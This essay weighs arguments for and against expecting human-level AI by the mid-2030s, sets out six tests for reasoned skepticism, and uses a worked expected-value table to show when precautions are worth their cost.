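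Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought human-level AI might be only 10 or 20 years away and wanted to start preparing immediately. People with "long" timelines answered that nothing suggested it would come in the next 30 years, so the world should deal with bias, surveillance and poor working conditions instead. Toner thinks that debate was reasonable regardless of which side was right.

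Many well-known doubters now say AGI is 10 or 20 years away. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord gives Ege Erdil as an example of someone with a long timeline, because Erdil's midpoint for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* says "slow timelines ain't what they used to be". Today's skeptics therefore often accept timelines that were once considered a reason to start preparing.

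One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Toner's claim holds only for people she knows in tech circles. Two months earlier, someone had asked a room full of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed and said not in their lifetimes. The commenter has a point. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, a quarter of the answers gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, so many people even within the field haven't changed their minds.

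Toner's argument is therefore stronger evidence about the best-known skeptics than about experts in general. Still, someone who calls AGI science fiction can no longer cite Yann LeCun or François Chollet as agreeing, since both think people could build it within a working lifetime, even if not with language models.

### Six questions for skeptics and believers

Williams's and Toner's points suggest six questions to ask about anyone who doubts that AGI is near. The questions apply equally well to people who are sure that it is.

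One sign of reasoned skepticism is that the person says which claim they deny. Someone who says AI won't change everything may be denying that it will be able to do most cognitive work, that firms will adopt it quickly, that growth will take off, or that superintelligence will follow. Williams separates direction from speed and scale, which is useful because it makes people specify what they doubt.

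Reasoned skepticism rests on reasons that bear on the specific claim in doubt. A century and a half of steady economic growth, for example, is a reason to doubt explosive growth, but hardly any reason to doubt that a machine will be able to draft a contract.

A reasoned skeptic answers the strongest opposing case. Someone who only points out that Elon Musk's predicted dates for AGI keep slipping hasn't dealt with METR's measurements, which don't depend on anything Musk says.

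Reasoned skepticism fits what AI can do today, so it has to change as AI improves. In early 2025 a skeptic could reasonably say that no language model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, but that claim is now out of date.

One test of reasoned skepticism is what evidence would change the skeptic's mind. Many of Toner's skeptics passed by moving their dates when AI improved. The forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks most technologies level off after a burst of growth, also passed, because he made a prediction that anyone can now see was wrong. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 2005 he predicted internet use would level off at about 72% of the population. In the US it is now around 92%.

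Reasoned skepticism is no more confident than its arguments allow. This follows from Williams's admission that nobody has a knockdown argument. The forum writer who put the probability of AGI by 2032 below 1 in 1,000 gave relevant reasons, but they couldn't support a probability that low.

The questions about relevance and the opposing case matter most, because dismissal means rejecting a claim without weighing it or for reasons unrelated to its truth. Overconfidence is a milder fault. Someone can do well on all six questions and still be wrong about AGI.

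### Four skeptical views

In September 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. The computer scientist Cal Newport replied the next day, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether one is possible. He thinks such a machine is "many, many key technical innovations" away and that larger language models won't be nearly enough.

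Newport makes clear that he is denying claims about superintelligence, not AGI, although headlines about fairy tales tend to blur the two. He accepts that millions of software developers already use AI agents with few problems. His claim that nobody knows how to build superintelligence is relevant, but if it is true, nobody can count the innovations still missing, so his estimate of "many, many" is a guess.

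Newport is weakest when he responds to the opposing case. AI companies expect their models to help invent what is missing, and he answers that Silicon Valley has been making this claim since the 1960s. The age of an idea isn't evidence against it, especially once people have started to measure whether it is happening. METR's study of Anthropic came out two months after his post, so he couldn't have addressed it, but he could have said what result would change his mind. He meant the post as a short summary of an earlier essay, which partly excuses the gaps. His other complaint, that companies chasing superintelligence run reckless experiments, doesn't depend on any of this and is much better supported.

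A commenter on the essay went further and tried to prove that superintelligence is impossible, using Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The proof works only if a superintelligent machine must never make a mistake and can decide every logical question. The commenter then conceded that machines could make fewer mistakes than people, and that possibility is all most people in this debate are worried about.

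The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, described AGI in 2025 as a myth that serves commercial interests. It argues that the promise of AGI sustains investment, makes the companies' plans look inevitable, and gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI that people already use. It supports this with good examples. A former head of Google played down the climate costs of data centers by arguing that AGI had the best chance of solving climate change. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

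The institute's account of who gains from talk about AGI is reasoned and persuasive, but the institute also treats it as a reason to think AGI isn't close, and its direct evidence for that is thin. It cites a survey in which 76% of researchers doubted that scaling current methods would be enough, but that doesn't show when they expect AGI. It also claims that AI can only remix what people have made, which AI's mathematical results in 2026 have made outdated. And it says that companies "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", though a few pages later it quotes the industry's claim as two years.

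Other skeptics say AGI is too poorly defined to be near or far. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* (2026) doubts superintelligence because nobody has settled what intelligence means, and asks whether intelligence lies in the model or in the data centers and staff behind it. Toner also dislikes the term AGI and prefers the vaguer "human-level AI" because it prompts people to ask "human-level at what?"

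Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can't pinpoint the moment they enter it, but they know they will, and they are right to bring ropes. The vagueness matters more as they get close, and he thinks AGI is already "a bit misty". The comparison seems right to a point, but it doesn't help people compare one forecaster's 2030 with another's 2045, because the two forecasters may mean different things by AGI.

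The objection that "AGI" has no clear meaning counts equally against saying that AGI is near and saying that it is far away. Anyone who raises it should answer a question that doesn't use the word, such as whether customers will be able to buy a system by 2036 that outperforms nine in ten professionals at every desk job. The Forecasting Research Institute asks almost exactly that. People may still decline to guess, but the unclear definition is no longer a reason to.

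Pinker's more substantial version of the argument is that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can increase forever, that any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that even an intelligent one can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), answers that a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though "size" has many dimensions. He also cites research in which one common factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores across very different tests.

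Alexander is right that GPT-6 is plainly more capable than GPT-3, whatever intelligence is. He also says that Pinker has doubted since 2019 that each generation of models would be much better than the last, and has been wrong each time. That record suggests Pinker's skepticism fits poorly with what AI can do. But the cruise ship analogy doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments, because a ship doesn't have to wait for laboratory results. His point is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would cure every disease within a year, but not to doubt that AI could do a lawyer's paperwork.

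Ben Moll and Alex Imas do best of the four. They say exactly what they doubt, accept nearly everything optimists say about AI's abilities, and present the growth model that predicts an explosion before explaining why they distrust it. They have also bet money on future growth. They fall short only on the last question, where "extremely unlikely" is probably a little too strong.

### Believers who wave skeptics away

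People who expect AGI soon can be dismissive too. In *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), Mowshowitz sorts people by which of three claims, or "pills", they accept: that AI can do what it already does, that it will soon do much more, and that it will eventually do almost everything better than people. He considers people reasonable only if they accept at least two.

Mowshowitz is right that anyone who judges AI by what it got wrong years ago isn't being reasonable. But his second pill also includes the belief that growth will accelerate and many jobs will disappear. By that standard, an economist who expects very capable AI but slow adoption is unreasonable, however good the argument. Mowshowitz also says most economists have taken at most the first pill. That doesn't fit Karger's survey, in which 69 economists gave on average a 61% chance that AI would be far more capable by 2030, although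 they weren't a random sample of the profession.

Alexander tells Pinker that his writing on AI has been "dishonorable" and says he would have preferred a duel, but he answers Pinker's arguments first. The AI Futures Project does better. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against each of six claims from Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology". The project's members have also debated Narayanan and Kapoor in person. Readers may disagree with its conclusions, but they can see which claims are in dispute.

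In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues say that AGI is already here. They define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and conclude that, insofar as individual humans have it, current language models do too.

Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, according to Johnson, who wrote about their comment for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next includes Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues say that models have reached the lower two, and that it would be unfair to demand the third.

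The comment directly answers the objection that models only parrot their training data, by pointing to models that solve unpublished mathematics problems. Its weak step is the inference from passing hard exams to doing "almost all" cognitive tasks. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the research jobs that take a person two to four hours. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out that the comment treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. A person of average ability has general intelligence, but most forecasters use "AGI" to mean something closer to a whole office of skilled professionals.

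Chen and colleagues rightly complain that some skeptics always predict failure just beyond whatever AI has achieved. But the same complaint applies to their own position, because they class many of the things AI lacks as inessential to intelligence. They should say which failure would have counted against their view.

The blogger treeofwoe, in *Well, That Happened Fast* (2026), then cites the comment as evidence of a consensus, because the world's most prestigious journal and the investment firm Sequoia Capital had both declared that AGI was here. But the comment gave the opinion of four academics rather than the journal, and Sequoia invests in AI companies. The reputations of the journal and Sequoia are some evidence that the idea has become respectable, but they are little evidence of what the systems can do.

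### Hype, religion and money

The most common reason people give for ignoring AGI is "it's hype", followed closely by "they profit from it" and "it sounds like religion". All three can be true even if AGI is near.

If a chief executive would call AGI near whether or not it was true, the claim gives Ben no reason to raise or lower his 10% estimate. Lowering it would make sense only if executives were less likely to call AGI near when it is near than when it isn't, and nobody argues that. The internet changed the economy even though investors lost fortunes on overhyped internet companies in 2000.

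People on both sides also have something to gain, which doesn't by itself make their claims false. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that some of those who warn about AI are chief executives hoping for regulation that keeps out competitors. LeCun raised more than a billion dollars for an alternative to language models.

Some skeptics compare belief in near-term AGI to religion. Eryk Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, says that attending a conference on AGI as a skeptic is like attending a service for someone else's faith. The forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* lists "millennialist" talk and an insular community as reasons for doubt. Fisher and Severini describe a historical precedent, in which the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a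 straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Failed prophecies are a good reason to start from a low probability when someone predicts the end of the world as we know it, and to discount the enthusiasm of a group whose members mostly talk to one another. But they have no bearing on whether METR timed its tasks correctly. Someone who has already set a low starting probability because of them shouldn't also use them as a reason to ignore METR's measurements.

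Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) criticizes journalists for accepting the Anthropic employees' warnings without asking where they came from. This criticism of journalists is sound, but the article then says that the real counter-argument is about framing, not numbers or probabilities. If so, the counter-argument gives no reason to revise the probability.

Calling the idea science fiction does not help much either. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026) does this with machines that rise up and take over. Novelists imagine some things that later happen, as Jules Verne did when he sent people to the moon in an 1865 novel, and many more that don't, so a novel is no evidence either way.

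### The argument that dismissal is no longer reasonable

The case against dismissing near-term AGI has three premises:

1. Nothing we know rules out a machine that does nearly all cognitive work.
2. The chance that someone builds one by the mid-2030s is at least a few percent.
3. If the chance is a few percent, some preparation is worth its cost.

If all three are true, treating AGI as not worth discussing is a mistake, even for someone who is fairly sure it won't come in time.

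The oldest objection to the first premise comes from philosophers such as John Searle, who argued that intelligence might be something only biology can produce. Fisher and Severini treat this as a question that science can't settle. We don't need to settle it here, because Searle's arguments concern whether a machine really understands. AGI in the sense forecasters use only has to do the work, such as drafting a sound contract, whether or not it understands what it wrote.

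People dispute the second premise, but it is more modest than it sounds. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think transformation by AI is inevitable, such as Ray Kurzweil, from those who think it is likely, and they rightly argue that the first group has a formidable burden of proof. The second premise claims only a chance of a few percent, which is much less than "likely", so its burden of proof is much lighter.

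One objection to this premise is that expert opinion is biased. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research program at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join AI companies. Fisher and Severini add that about 68% of respondents to one influential early survey came from conferences run by the survey's creators.

These biases exist, but they would have to be enormous to justify dismissal. Even if Ana gave the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 20% only a fifth of the weight and her own 0.1% the rest, her estimate would be about 4%. Selection also works in the other direction, since people who think the techniques are overrated are more likely to stay in universities.

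Williams's first reason for skepticism is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and it is a good one. It applies most strongly to predictions of explosive growth or of superintelligence within a couple of years, because nothing like either has ever happened. It applies less strongly to the claim that AI will be able to do desk work by 2035, since AI already does some of it and has been improving for years.

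A skeptic can start with a low probability of near-term AGI, but evidence can raise it. Suppose that at the end of 2024 Ana gave AGI by 2035 a 0.1% chance, and thought an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 would be 20 times as likely if AGI was coming as if it wasn't. The proof alone should have raised her estimate to about 2%. She can revise the 20, because mathematics is unusually easy to check, but she should have some number in mind. Schubert, whose own instincts are cautious, thinks in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) that caution favored long timelines ten or even five years ago but may no longer do so.

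Even if nobody can predict technology far ahead, that isn't a reason to give near-term AGI a low probability. The list of mistakes accompanying the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* includes "Treating 'we don't know' as permission to carry on as usual". Ord's own forecast for transformative AI has a midpoint of 2038 and an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He thinks almost everyone should have a range about that wide, which rules out being sure of either 2028 or "not in my lifetime".

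The objection to the third premise is that politicians have limited time, and attention to hypothetical superintelligence takes some of it away from the AI that is already turning down loan applications. This is the AI Now Institute's best argument, and the ITWeb writer makes it too. The institute also thinks that warnings about catastrophe make AI look powerful and help to sell it.

The cost is real and matters when deciding which precautions are worthwhile, but it has no effect on how likely AGI is. The cost is smaller when one measure serves both purposes, as outside testing and rules on disclosure do.

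### When a small chance is enough

*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* says that when philosophers confidently dismiss the risks of AI, it is often unclear whether they think the chance of harm is negligible or think we should ignore it even though it isn't.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion. If AGI arrives by 2035, the precaution averts a loss of $50 billion, and if not, the money is wasted. The precaution is worthwhile if the probability of AGI by 2035 is above 2%, because 2% of $50 billion is $1 billion.

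| Chance of AGI by 2035 | Expected loss averted | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Ana) | 0.05 | No |
| 2% | 1 | Breaks even |
| 5% | 2.5 | Yes |
| 10% (Ben) | 5 | Yes |
| 50% | 25 | Yes |
| 60% (Chloe) | 30 | Yes |

Ben and Chloe can argue for years about whether AGI is likely and still agree to pay, as can two people who put its probability at 5% and 50%. Only Ana's position leads to a different choice.

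The numbers are invented, and changing them changes who agrees. If the precaution works only one time in ten, the probability has to be above 20% to justify it, and Ben no longer supports it. The same happens if it costs 10 instead. The calculation can also account for attention taken from other problems. If spending the same 1 on present-day harms would do 3 worth of good, the precaution has to do more than 3 worth of expected good, which requires a probability above 6%. Ben would still pay for the precaution, but someone at 5% should spend the money on present-day harms.

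Mowshowitz thinks that almost everything politicians were seriously considering in August 2026, such as safety testing, audits and disclosure, was cheap enough to make sense without any belief in superintelligence. An international halt to frontier AI, which is also under discussion, would be expensive, so the case for it depends heavily on whether the probability is 10% or 60%.

Waiting for certainty also has risks. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as normal because the experts also think it may well not erupt. Ord expects the uncertainty about AGI to last until it is nearly here, when only blunt responses will be left.

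Anyone can use this reasoning to justify a precaution against almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. If the loss is 5,000 instead of 50, the precaution is worthwhile at a probability of 0.02%, and even Ana should pay. Skeptics are right to distrust arguments that depend on imagining such a disaster. The example with a loss of 50 doesn't, but it does need a probability of at least 2%.
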